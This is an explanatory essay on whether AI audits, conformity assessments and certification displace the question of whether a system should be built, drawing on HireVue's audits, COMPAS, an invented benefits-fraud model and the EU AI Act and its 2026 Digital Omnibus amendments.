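# Do Audits and Compliance Crowd Out the Question of Whether an AI System Should Be Built?

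## The dispute and the reviews it concerns

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and company practices that direct how organisations develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of it consists of technical compliance, which means using tests and documents to show that a system meets stated requirements. This work usually begins after someone has decided to build the system. Critics say that it therefore passes over the foundational question of whether anyone should build or use the system at all, for what purpose, and who may decide. Some also say that the testing and documenting draw money and attention away from that question.

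### One system, two sets of questions

The American vendor HireVue sells software that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews and short computer games. In 2020 it let two outside reviewers examine the software. One was ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of harmful algorithms. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers a product for early-career applicants. The software scores each applicant on qualities such as adaptability and dependability, then ranks the applicants. The employer interviews the highest-ranked in person, rejects the lowest-ranked, and has a human reviewer look at the rest.

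An auditor would ask questions like these:

- Do the scores match the ones that trained human reviewers would have given?
- Do men and women, and applicants of different ages and ethnic groups, pass at similar rates?
- Did the developer test the software on data that it had not used for training?
- Does the software collect more personal information than it needs?
- Do applicants receive a clear account of how it works?

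The first two come from ORCAA's work. The others appear in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), in which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes its audits. Most have a measurable answer. The usual way to compare pass rates is to divide the lowest group's rate by the highest group's. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.70/0.75, or about 0.93, which is above the 0.8 that American hiring guidelines use as a practical threshold.

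Someone asking whether the software should exist would start elsewhere:

- Can anybody predict how well a person will do a job from a recorded answer or a game?
- Is it acceptable to make people perform for a machine before an employer will consider them?
- Would an ordinary structured interview or a trial task serve better?
- Which applicants will face the software, and can they refuse it?
- Who gave the vendor or the employer the right to settle these matters for them?

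A system can satisfy every item on the auditor's list and still be one that should not be built. For example, a program that chose applicants by coin toss would pass the pass-rate test, given enough applicants.

### The kinds of review

An audit examines a system or an organisation against set criteria, before or after the system goes into use. *AI auditing* (2024) defines it as an independent assessment of a chosen target against "articulated expectations", aimed at accountability, and leaves both the target and the expectations open. Under this definition, an auditor could examine whether a hiring tool should exist at all. Whoever sets the criteria limits what the audit covers. ORCAA's audit of a HireVue product was about fairness and bias, and HireVue chose the product, though ORCAA encouraged it to pick a difficult one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment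 of the leading AI companies, would let auditors define the criteria.

Writers also classify audits by who performs them, but they define the categories differently. A first-party audit is a company's audit of its own product, and a third-party audit is performed by an independent outsider. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines a second-party audit as one performed by a customer or other contractual partner, or by someone the partner hires. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) defines it as one performed by a contractor to the developer. ORCAA worked for the company whose software it examined, so its audit is second-party under the latter definition, though many people would call it third-party. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) also distinguishes outsiders who can see internal information from those who must treat the system as a black box. Auditors may not use all the access they are offered.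 ORCAA did not look at HireVue's training data or code, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), although HireVue said it had set no limits.

The outcome of a bad audit depends on who has the power to act. The companies the ICO audited had agreed to take part, and they accepted all 296 of its auditors' recommendations, 97% in full and 3% in part. The ICO's seven key recommendations all concern how to run such tools lawfully and accurately. ORCAA listed remedial steps for HireVue and took the company's word on which ones it had completed.

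In a conformity assessment, a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes the process under the EU AI Act, in which the provider of a high-risk system signs a declaration of conformity and attaches a CE label. An independent organisation called a notified body examines the documentation and development process for some systems, and providers assess the others themselves. A provider whose system fails must correct it or keep it off the market.

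An impact assessment is a structured forecast of a system's effects on people, usually made in advance and usually by the body that builds or uses the system. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, compared the practice across five fields, including environmental protection and human rights. They found no universal definition of an impact, so the people who design an assessment must choose which effects count. Of all these reviews, impact assessment comes closest to the foundational question of whether to build a system, because forecasting a project's effects requires comparing the world with and without it. But an assessment does not itself prevent or repair anything, so someone else must have the authority to change or stop the project. Watkins and colleagues also warn that assessments tend to turn questions of ethics and justice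 into compliance exercises.

Certification is a written attestation, normally from an outside body, that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. A technical standard is the document that sets the requirements, and a standards body or professional association usually writes it. Certification can come before or after a system goes on sale, and failing to get certified prevents a sale only where a law or a customer requires the certificate. One review can rely on another. When people told ORCAA that they feared a leak of candidates' videos, HireVue pointed to its security certifications, including one under the international standard ISO 27001, and ORCAA accepted this because security was outside its expertise.

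### The parts of the foundational question

"Should this exist?" is really five questions, and a system can do well on some and badly on others.

One question is whether the purpose is legitimate. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025), a computer scientist at Princeton, discusses COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed in 2016 that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that this disparity had never existed. Courts would still be detaining people because of a forecast, and whether a state may do that is a separate debate. The purpose of hiring software is easier to defend, since few people object to employers choosing their staff. Critics object mostly to the means.

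The next question is whether the system can work. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, want this settled while people are deliberating over whether to build it. They take the term "validity" from the theory of testing, where it concerns whether a tool measures or predicts what its makers intend. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, list seven flaws that engineers cannot easily remove from software that predicts individuals' futures and then makes decisions about them. Some of these flaws concern validity. Developers often have to predict a stand-in for what they care about, such as healthcare costs in place of healthcare needs, and many events in a life are hard to predict with any method. The paper cites a sepsis prediction tool from the health technology company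 Epic, which claimed an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A later study measured 0.63.

Auditors can examine this part, and sometimes do. Narayanan writes that, as far as he knows, vendors of hiring software have never opened themselves to independent audits of validity. HireVue is a partial exception. The psychologist Richard Landers was its other reviewer in 2020, and the summary of his audit that HireVue (2020) published has sections on validity. Much of its evidence on video interviews concerns how well the software predicts the average rating from trained human evaluators. Landers thought the agreement among those evaluators was somewhat low, though he judged the company's practices good overall. He relied on what HireVue told and showed him, over 18 hours of meetings and reading. Agreement with human raters is also weaker evidence than a link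 between scores and later job performance, since job performance is what an employer wants to know about.

The third part is whether there is a better means without AI. Answering it requires treating not building as a real option and examining it as closely as the others. The comparison can favour building. Narayanan concedes that traditional interviews are not very effective, and suspects that employers buy software partly to avoid facing how poor their hiring is. ORCAA started from a similar premise but concluded, more hopefully, that a documented model is easier to check than the private judgement of many interviewers. *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026 by the ICO, the British regulator, credits automated tools with handling large numbers of applications quickly and consistently.

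The dispute is also about who bears the harm. According to Narayanan, employers seldom use these tools to hire the engineers and psychologists who build them, but use them heavily for shop and call-centre jobs. Standard fairness measures compare groups within a single system, so they do not capture this pattern. Watkins and colleagues add that cost-benefit reasoning can be used to excuse severe harm to a few people for small benefits to many.

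The last issue is authority. ORCAA interviewed organisations that spoke for minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and their concerns shaped the list of remedies, but they had no vote on whether the product should continue. Wang and colleagues argue that any system of the type they criticise should be considered illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids the seven flaws.

### Ways of saying no

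People can refuse an AI system's purpose, refuse its design, or delay it until it meets a condition. Technology workers who campaign against military contracts refuse a purpose, and a better model would not satisfy them. HireVue rejected a design but kept the purpose when it stopped analysing applicants' faces on video and went on scoring what they said. The ICO's auditors favoured delay for tools that make hiring decisions with no human involved, saying the software should reach its target accuracy before it processes anyone's personal information. If nobody can meet the condition, delay amounts to refusal.

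Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, distinguish two kinds of refusal by when they happen. Non-development is an organisation's decision not to build a proposed system. Abandonment is its decision to stop building or using one, before or after release. Chappidi and Singh treat neither decision as good or bad in itself, since an organisation can abandon a useless tool or a helpful one. They also note that non-development is hard to study because evidence is less likely to be published when a system is never built.

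The reasons for a refusal can be disputed even when it is well publicised, as with HireVue's decision to drop facial analysis. HireVue (2021) announced the decision in the same press release as ORCAA's favourable audit result, and said that better language analysis had left the visual component with little to add. EPIC (2021), an American privacy group, connected the decision to its complaint to the Federal Trade Commission a year earlier, which called the company's tools unproven and invasive. ORCAA recorded that the phase-out had begun before its audit. Research, outside pressure and commercial caution may all have contributed, and the public documents do not show how much each mattered.

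### Omission and crowding out

People in this dispute often conflate two claims. The omission claim is that compliance regimes leave out the question of whether an AI system should be built. The crowding-out claim is that compliance work makes people less likely to ask that question or to act on the answer.

Reading a law, standard or audit protocol can settle the omission claim. The reader checks whether the text includes a duty to consider each of the five parts and whether it gives anyone the power to refuse. The answer may differ between parts, since a protocol can cover validity thoroughly without addressing the system's purpose.

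Crowding out is a claim about cause. It means that compliance work lowers the share of proposed systems that an organisation seriously considers not building, compared with what that share would be if the work disappeared and all else stayed the same. Nobody can observe the same organisation with and without the work at the same time, so a researcher needs a substitute for the missing case, such as similar firms just outside a law's reach or the same firms before the law took effect.

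The two figures might also be equal. ORCAA remarked that most companies commission no independent audit of their algorithms, and if a company would never have questioned its own product, an auditor's failure to do so changes nothing. Or *p*₁ might be larger. Chappidi and Singh list the burden of regulation among the reasons organisations drop AI projects, and one company told the ICO that its audit had "definitely prompted" it to look for gaps in its impact assessments. Narayanan, who criticises bias audits, finds it unclear whether the push for fairness merely fails to help or makes matters worse, and says the idea that small improvements forestall deeper reform is hard to test. He also observes that vendors won good publicity from bias audits while avoiding scrutiny of validity. That fits the crowding-out claim, but the vendors might have avoided such scrutiny anyway.

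Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the dispute. Legal texts can show what the law leaves out, but not the effects of the omission. The reports that employers publish under an audit law, such as New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring software, show what companies produce when required to, but not what they would otherwise have discussed. Interviews and observation inside organisations can uncover a mechanism, such as a review team spending all its hours on paperwork, but few organisations admit researchers. Records of abandoned systems identify who stopped a project and the reasons they gave, though public scandals are heavily overrepresented. Surveys record what people say they would refuse. Randomised experiments give the cleanest comparison, but usually involve hypothetical choices by people who lose nothing by refusing. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose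 systems of their time, company policies and conduct can indicate whether an auditor's finding has ever had the power to stop a training run. Where a regulator, in AI or another field, must decide whether a project may proceed at all, its record can show how often it refuses permission.

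## The argument that compliance leaves out whether to build

The critics' case took shape in the late 2010s, when much of the academic work on AI ethics concerned bias. Powles and Nissenbaum (2018), in *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, accepted that bias was real but called it "a captivating diversion". They wrote that bias has social causes, so engineers can never fully remove it by adjusting a model. Fixing it can also do harm, they argued, since a face recognition system that gets better at identifying women of colour can be used to watch them more effectively. The effort to fix bias also takes attention from a larger question: "Should we be building these systems at all?" They thought that admitting to bias could even suit a company, because it can concede a flaw and promise to reduce it while everyone still assumes that the system will be built.

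A year later the legal scholar Frank Pasquale divided work on algorithmic accountability into two waves in an LPE Project post, *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*. People in the first wave try to improve existing systems, while people in the second ask whether anyone should use those systems at all and, if so, who should govern them. If face recognition often misidentifies members of minorities, for example, a first-wave reformer wants to make it more accurate for them, while a second-wave critic wants to ban it or license it only for socially useful purposes.

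Legal scholars have since extended the complaint from bias research to regulation as a whole. Assembled from their work and the earlier essays, the argument has five premises:

1. Some AI systems should not exist, even if they work as their makers intend.
2. Audits, assessments and certificates start from a system that someone has already decided to build, and they serve to make it fit for use.
3. Reviewers favour harms they can measure, and they settle questions of policy as if those were technical.
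4. Nobody else reliably asks whether to build the system.
5. Once a system has passed a review, people are less likely to ask.

The argument supports the omission claim without its last premise, but needs that premise to support the crowding-out claim as well. The first premise explains why either claim would matter, since leaving out the question of whether to build would do no harm if every system were worth building once repaired.

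### Systems that should not exist

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) uses satire to show that a company can run a monstrous system responsibly. The fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, turns elderly people into food. Its software searches social media data for people with few social ties, picks out those who look older than 60 in photographs, and sends drones to collect them. The narrators are researchers who help the company meet three popular standards for ethical algorithms: fairness, accountability and transparency.

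For fairness, they test the software on 900 images. It selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender, but only 1.9% of African-American trans women. The company gathers data on 3,000 more people, and afterwards the rate for every group is between 41.2% and 56.9%. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest rises from under 0.02 to 0.72. The rate for those white men is unchanged, and the rates are more equal because the software now selects more people from every other group.

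For accountability, each person gets ten seconds to object before a human operator reviews the case, and relatives have 30 days to appeal afterwards. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision, and the company promises not to sue outsiders who audit its software. The narrators then admit that a critic might object to "making people into sausage" at all.

The satire shows that a system can do well on all three standards and still have an indefensible purpose. It cannot show how often this happens, because mulching is an invented example. There is more dispute about which real systems have indefensible purposes. Hartzog (2023), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, asked a US Senate subcommittee to prohibit emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring, and fully automated hiring and firing, among other practices. He also thinks face surveillance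 is too dangerous for anyone ever to deploy safely, though he grants that there is room for debate.

Even opponents of this view partly agree with it. Adam Thierer, an American writer on technology policy, wants innovation to be free by default. But in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a post for the Technology Liberation Front, he accepts that autonomous weapons call for a precautionary approach and says that some algorithmic profiling by the police may too. So the two sides disagree mainly about how many systems call for precaution and who must prove that they do.

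### What a review takes for granted

Risk regulation is law that seeks to identify and reduce the risks of an activity, usually while letting it proceed. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, calls it "techno-correctionist", a term she takes from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. It assumes that somebody must fix a technology so that people can use it. This assumption comes partly from the word "risk". Kaminski notes that people take on a risk for the sake of a benefit, whereas they try to avoid a danger. A lawmaker who describes a system's harms as risks has therefore partly accepted the system.

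Kaminski presents this as a tendency with exceptions. Risk regulation can also keep a product out of use, as when American regulators hold back new medicines and nuclear reactors until they judge them safe enough. The more a law relies on bans or central licensing, the less techno-correctionist it is. Kaminski compared five laws, bills and frameworks for AI. The EU AI Act, then still a draft, and a bill in Washington State contained bans, and the EU's data protection law arguably does too. None of the five had a true licensing system, in which a regulator must approve a product before anyone may use it. The Washington bill came close because it would have required the state's chief information officer to approve each assessment, but it covered only public agencies. Her comparison supports the premise for most of the five, but also shows that lawmakers can choose differently.

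She is more critical of how risk regulation handles measurement. A formal risk analysis multiplies the probability of an event by the size of the harm. A harm that nobody can count tends to drop out of the calculation or get a number that conceals a judgement. Her example comes from food safety, where American regulators settled on a conversion factor of one hundred to work out what animal studies of carcinogens implied for people. The figure looked scientific but was a policy decision. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "science charade" for this practice of presenting policy choices in technical language, which makes it hard for outsiders to see that there was a choice to contest.

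Kaminski expects the same trouble with AI. The draft EU AI Act required providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance. She asks how anyone could test for harm to dignity or autonomy this way. She acknowledges that risk assessment can be qualitative, so regulators do not have to ignore such harms. But a provider who must show test results has a reason to focus on the harms that can be tested.

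### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office screens 100,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 are committing fraud. Its model flags 80% of the fraudsters (800 people) and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else (4,950 people). Only about 14% of the 5,750 people flagged are committing fraud.

Suppose the claimants belong to two groups of equal size with the same rate of fraud, and the model has the same error rates for both. The model then flags 5.75% of each group. The impact ratio is 1.0, the best possible score, so an auditor who tested only for bias would find no problem.

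An auditor with a wider brief would look at the money. Each check costs the office 200 euros.

| | 1,000 euros recovered per case | 2,000 euros recovered per case |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 5,750 checks | 1,150,000 | 1,150,000 |
| Recovered from 800 cases | 800,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Result for the office | loss of 350,000 | gain of 450,000 |

The scheme breaks even at about 1,438 euros per case. If the office recovers only 1,000 euros, the auditor will catch the loss, and the office has a good reason to drop the model. Technical compliance can therefore lead the office to reject a model, if whoever sets the criteria includes the right ones.

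The profitable version is harder to judge. A gain of 450,000 euros comes to about 91 euros for each of the 4,950 wrongful investigations. If the lost time, worry or delayed payments from an investigation harm an innocent claimant by more than that amount, the claimants' losses exceed the gain. The auditor can do this division, but somebody must decide what it is worth to an innocent person not to be under suspicion, and whether money is a suitable measure of it. A defender of the scheme could reply that every form of fraud control troubles some innocent people, and that checks on claimants chosen at random would be right 1% of the time instead of 14%. An opponent could answer that the office should then do far fewer checks. Neither has made a technical mistake. If the office writes "no more than 5% wrong flags" into its testing plan, it settles this disagreement without appearing to do so.

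The office could go further and adopt all four of the approaches that Hartzog, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Against AI Half Measures*, consider inadequate on their own. Transparency would mean publishing how the model works. A claimant who understands why the office picked her may still be unable to do anything about it, because seeing inside a system does not bring the power to govern it. Bias mitigation would change nothing here, because the ratio is already perfect. Hartzog and colleagues add that choosing between mathematical definitions of fairness is itself political, and that a more accurate system can be more dangerous because it is more attractive to people who would abuse it. They also argue that privacy-protecting technologies cannot make a system acceptable if its purpose is harmful.

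A code of ethics would help little without someone to enforce it. Hartzog and colleagues observe that companies readily promise to avoid practices that were never part of their business but say nothing about the doubtful ones that earn money. Individual control would mean asking claimants for their consent, but people who depend on benefits cannot realistically refuse. Relying on consent also reduces the matter to thousands of private choices, when the question is how a public office should treat people in general.

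Hartzog and colleagues would keep most of these measures. They regard transparency and technical improvement as foundations for stronger rules, and audits as necessary but not sufficient. They criticize lawmakers who adopt such measures and go no further.

### Whether anyone else asks

A review that omits whether a system should be built does little damage if a legislature, a board of directors or a minister has already decided that question. Hartzog and colleagues doubt that legislatures do. They write that Maryland's 2024 law on how the police may use face recognition may contain meaningful limits, but that it also legitimised the practice. They call the question of whether a particular system should exist the "micro existential question", to distinguish it from the debate over human extinction.

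The Maryland case is weaker evidence than it looks, because legislators who set limits on a technology may have considered a ban and rejected it, and the text of their law would be the same either way. Companies also sometimes ask whether to build. Hartzog and colleagues mention that technology companies at first resisted the most dangerous tools, such as face recognition, but doubt that such restraint can last in an unregulated industry, where any competitor can take the money instead. So the premise is too strong if it means that nobody ever asks. A more plausible version is that nobody is required to, and that one organisation's refusal does not bind the rest.

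The remaining premise is that a successful review discourages people from asking whether a system should be built. Hartzog told the senators that half measures may give lawmakers "a false sense of security" and persuade the public that new systems are little to worry about. His main example is face recognition. He says lawmakers and companies responded to the technology with demands for transparency, ethical principles, less bias and consent, while other companies collected enormous numbers of faces from the open web. Powles and Nissenbaum go further, writing that the preoccupation with bias "denies us the possibility of asking" whether to build. Their essay is about bias research, not audits as such, though Powles has elsewhere listed "the procedural" among the seductive diversions of AI debates.

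These are reasons to suspect crowding out, but they do not establish it. The companies that collected faces might have done so whatever lawmakers were discussing. Powles and Nissenbaum asked their question in 2018, at the height of the interest in bias, and within a year Pasquale could point to a group of researchers and advocates who were asking it too. Work on bias may have drawn people to the subject who then asked further questions. The critics' essays include no comparison between organisations that could show which account is right.

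### Objections and replies

Pasquale thought the two waves were "largely complementary". Researchers who examined existing systems had made the public aware of the systems' faults, and critics who wanted to stop systems had slowed deployment enough for others to reform them. He cited Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which used automated methods to demand money from benefit recipients. The government reversed parts of it after a public outcry. An opponent of the invented benefits office would want the auditor's figure of 14%.

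A refusal based on a fault lasts only until somebody fixes the fault. Boing Boing's *Second wave Algorithmic Accountability* (2019) relays an example from Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. According to Cohn, Chinese face recognition worked badly on people of African descent until the state persuaded an African country to share its database of driving licences. Anyone who had opposed the system only for its inaccuracy would then have had no objection left. Audits therefore help most when people doubt that a system works, and much less when they reject its purpose.

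A related objection is that bans and audits can coexist. The draft EU AI Act banned some uses and required assessments for others, and Hartzog asked the Senate for both, expecting firm prohibitions to make audits more effective. These examples show that the two are compatible, which few critics deny. Their reply is about the systems that no ban covers. Kaminski thinks the draft Act's categories were probably too sharp, because a system was either banned completely, subject to an assessment, or not regulated at all. The provider of a system just outside the banned list has to document it, but nobody has to consider whether it should exist. A statute that includes both tools also doesn't determine how much time officials give to each.

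Refusing to build a system also does harm, often to people who never learn what they missed. Thierer calls this "the hidden cost of saying no", a phrase he borrows from the scientist Martin Rees. If the benefits office turns down the profitable version of its model, it gives up 450,000 euros that it could have paid to people in need. Mental health apps are a real example. A patient who cannot afford a professional may be better off with the software, though Pasquale's second-wave critics worry that cheap software will replace trained and empathetic professionals.

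Critics can acknowledge these losses without abandoning their position. A fair comparison between building and not building has to include the benefits that people would forgo, but critics can ask that it also include the harms of building. Powles and Nissenbaum complain of a "colossal asymmetry between societal cost and private gain", meaning that the people who profit from automated systems seldom bear the harms. Pasquale makes a similar point about lending apps in Kenya, which bring credit to people whom banks had ignored, at a cost that can reach 100% a year. Counting only the new borrowers would make the apps look like a success because it would leave out what those borrowers pay.

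With a general-purpose system, it is unclear what anyone would be approving or refusing. A fraud model has one purpose that people can argue about, but a large language model can draft a letter, write software or rank benefit claimants. The obvious solution is to judge each use separately, and *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the mulching satire with two of the same authors, shows why that is still necessary. In it, a company instructs a language model to be "a helpful and harmless assistant" and has it choose whom to kill. The company adapts the model to the values of 32 communities and measures success by how closely the killing rate for each group matches what the community wanted. The model earns a safety certificate through tests that include 4,000 scenarios, although the company admits that these do not measure moral correctness. The model's flexibility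 does not make its purpose harder to judge, because each community that adopts the service has an obvious one.

This answers the objection for decisions about use. It is a weaker answer for the decision to build the model, because no developer can list everything people will do with it. Hartzog and colleagues respond that no technology is neutral, since every design makes some tasks easier and cheaper. A developer can foresee some of those tasks and answer for them. That is reasonable, but a forecast across many uses will be less certain than a judgement about one fraud model.

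Even people who agree that a system should not exist may disagree about who is entitled to stop it. Powles and Nissenbaum end with the question "And who decides?", and the critics have not settled on an answer. Neither company engineers nor the critics have a public mandate, and a regulator has no authority to block a lawful product unless the law grants it. Pasquale's earlier essay, *Algorithms alone can’t meaningfully hold other algorithms accountable*, connected the question of who decides with the narrowness of existing reviews. He wrote that if engineers hold algorithms to account, accountability will usually mean collecting more data to make the algorithms less biased, whereas the public will raise broader issues.

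The best reply is that somebody always decides whether to build, and where no outsider has the power to refuse, the developer does. Powles and Nissenbaum want accountability mechanisms outside companies. According to a summary by the language company cApStAn, they also want it to always be possible to stop any automated system with high social costs. Hartzog proposes legislated bans and a licensing agency. Both proposals would need real powers. Kaminski warns that an assessment can require disclosure without imposing any substantive limits, as critics say of American environmental review, which informs the public about a project but prohibits nothing. The objection is therefore right about a gap in the critics' proposals, but it is not a reason to leave the decision with developers.

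Thierer's case is about where the law should start. Under the precautionary principle, a developer must show that a new technology is safe before releasing it. Under what he calls the proactionary principle, people may experiment unless critics can demonstrate serious harm through a cost-benefit analysis. He prefers the second because engineers learn from failure, and early restrictions deprive them of that experience. He argues that regulators who try to foresee every fault will restrict harmless products and still miss the real problems, while lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law can deal with problems that do arise. He would reserve the strictest controls for harms that are, for instance, highly probable, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life. The Center for Data Innovation (2018) made a similar case to American lawmakers, warning that Europe's data protection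 rules were about to leave Europe in the second tier of AI users.

Hartzog told the Senate that companies should have to justify their systems by proving that they will not harm people, because society currently carries the risk. He also distrusts the word "innovation", which he thinks can mean whatever a company needs it to mean. Almost no useful product, and hardly any medicine, could meet his standard if it were taken literally.

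Kaminski's analysis of American liability law is a more damaging reply to Thierer, whose approach depends on remedies after the fact. She expects lawsuits to fail for many harms from AI because the causes are hard to trace, the injuries are often small and cumulative, and the Supreme Court has made it difficult to sue over lost privacy. If the remedies are weak, the people harmed by an experiment bear the losses while everyone else learns from it. The benefits office could learn some things without harming anyone. It could run its model on old, closed cases and discover the 14% before it investigated anybody. But to learn what a wrongful investigation does to a claimant, it would have to ask people who had been through one.

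## What laws and standards ask before a system is built

Three features of each law or standard are relevant to the omission claim: whether somebody must consider a system's purpose, necessity and alternatives, who answers those questions, and whether a bad answer stops the project. The invented benefits office, with its model for choosing which claimants to investigate, is a convenient test case because each of these texts could apply to an office like it, depending on the country.

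### The uses that the EU bans

Article 5 of the *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2024, bans a short list of practices. For example, nobody may sell or use a system that predicts crimes from a person's profile or personality alone, that builds face databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the web, or that infers the emotions of workers and pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. The police may use live face recognition in public only for a few listed purposes, such as finding a kidnap victim.

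For these practices, the legislators did consider whether the system should exist, and decided it should not. A company that sells emotion recognition to offices cannot make its product legal by improving its accuracy or equalising its error rates.

The Commission has to review the list of prohibited practices every year, and in July 2026 the Parliament and Council lengthened it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudification" apps. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers any system that a provider intends for such images, and any other system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them if the provider has no reasonable safeguards. The first rule refuses a purpose, so an app for undressing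 strangers cannot comply. The second is an ordinary technical test, which the provider of a general image generator can meet with filters, refusal training and a procedure for dealing with misuse.

Even these bans cover only selling a system, putting it into service and using it, not building it. According to the Omnibus's recitals, which explain the law's aims, the new ban should not prevent providers from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. Few companies will pay to develop something they cannot sell, so a ban on sale often has the same effect as a ban on building. But a company with customers outside the EU can still build the system for them.

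The legislators also had to defend the new ban. In the recitals, they accept that it interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but argue that it is proportionate and closely tailored. The Act does not require a similar defence of the systems it allows.

### Risk management for everything else

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI used for the purposes listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and decisions about public benefits. HireVue's software would count as high-risk. The benefits office's model probably would too, since the office would use it to decide whose payments to reclaim.

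Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them and take measures against them. These include risks that arise when people use the system for its intended purpose or foreseeably misuse it. The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that suit that purpose. The provider chooses the purpose, and Article 9 does not require it to show that the purpose is a good one.

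Another paragraph of Article 9 narrows the task further, to risks "which may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through the system's design or development, or through technical information. If the fraud model flags one group too often because its training data were poor, the vendor can improve the data, so this risk counts. But some people object to the state putting claimants under suspicion because of a statistical forecast. The model does that even when it works properly, and no redesign would change it. On a literal reading, the vendor can leave this harm out.

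Article 9 contains one possible reason to stop. After the provider has taken measures to reduce risk, the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". If the provider cannot honestly make that judgement, the system does not conform and the provider may not sell it. However, the provider makes the judgement itself, and the article does not define "acceptable".

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues for a more demanding interpretation. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. If "combination" meant only multiplication, a harm with a severity of 1,000 and a probability of 1 in 100,000 would score 0.01, lower than the 0.5 for a harm with a severity of 1 and a probability of one half. The paper argues that multiplication is not enough on its own, because the Act treats some effects on rights as unacceptable however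 unlikely they are. It concludes that the Act seems to call for a balancing analysis, in which the risk to fundamental rights must be low enough given the system's purpose.

If courts accept this interpretation, providers will have to consider how important their system's purpose is, and a trivial purpose will justify less risk than an important one. Article 9 would then cover part of the question of whether a system should be built. But courts that apply a full proportionality test also consider whether a less intrusive means was available, and Article 9 does not require providers to look for one beyond their own system.

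### Conformity and the standards behind it

Under Article 43, providers of hiring, credit and benefits systems carry out their own conformity assessments. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by an outside notified body. Providers of AI in regulated products follow the existing assessment procedures for those products.

Whoever assesses the system checks it against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security. A notified body can refuse to certify a system for inaccuracy, but has no ground to refuse one for an objectionable purpose unless that purpose is on the banned list.

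Article 82 is an exception. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, may find that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. It must order the company responsible to remove the risk. If the harm comes from the system's purpose, the only way to remove it may be to withdraw the system. An authority could therefore use this power to consider whether a system should have been built, but only once the system is ready for sale or use, and only if the authority decides to investigate.

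The Act's requirements are general, so most providers will probably rely on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider who follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The committees that write the standards therefore strongly influence what the law requires in practice.

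Most of the standards have not been published yet. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and a later one. The European Parliament's research service reported in an October 2026 update of its briefing *AI Act* that one harmonised standard had been published and the rest were still in development.

The one available standard, EN 18286, sets requirements for how organisations that provide AI systems define, implement and maintain a quality management system (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). Such a system is a set of written procedures and responsibilities. A company with excellent procedures can still use them to develop a worthless hiring test.

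The way these committees work is now disputed. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the process was. The Commission replied that it reviews each finished standard before publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, published on 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness. The dispute concerns policy as well as procedure, because a committee that decides how much error a benefits model may make is making the kind of hidden policy choice that Kaminski warned about.

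### What happened when the standards were late

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Parliament and Council explained that the standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without justification. Providers can therefore sell high-risk systems before the duties apply, although the Parliament and Council could have required them to wait for the standards.

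Providers with products already on the market gain more. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities, including the benefits office's, must comply by August 2030.

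Critics of regulation were dissatisfied too. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and called the changes "more cosmetic than real". Apart from the new bans, the Omnibus did change deadlines and paperwork more than what anyone has to consider.

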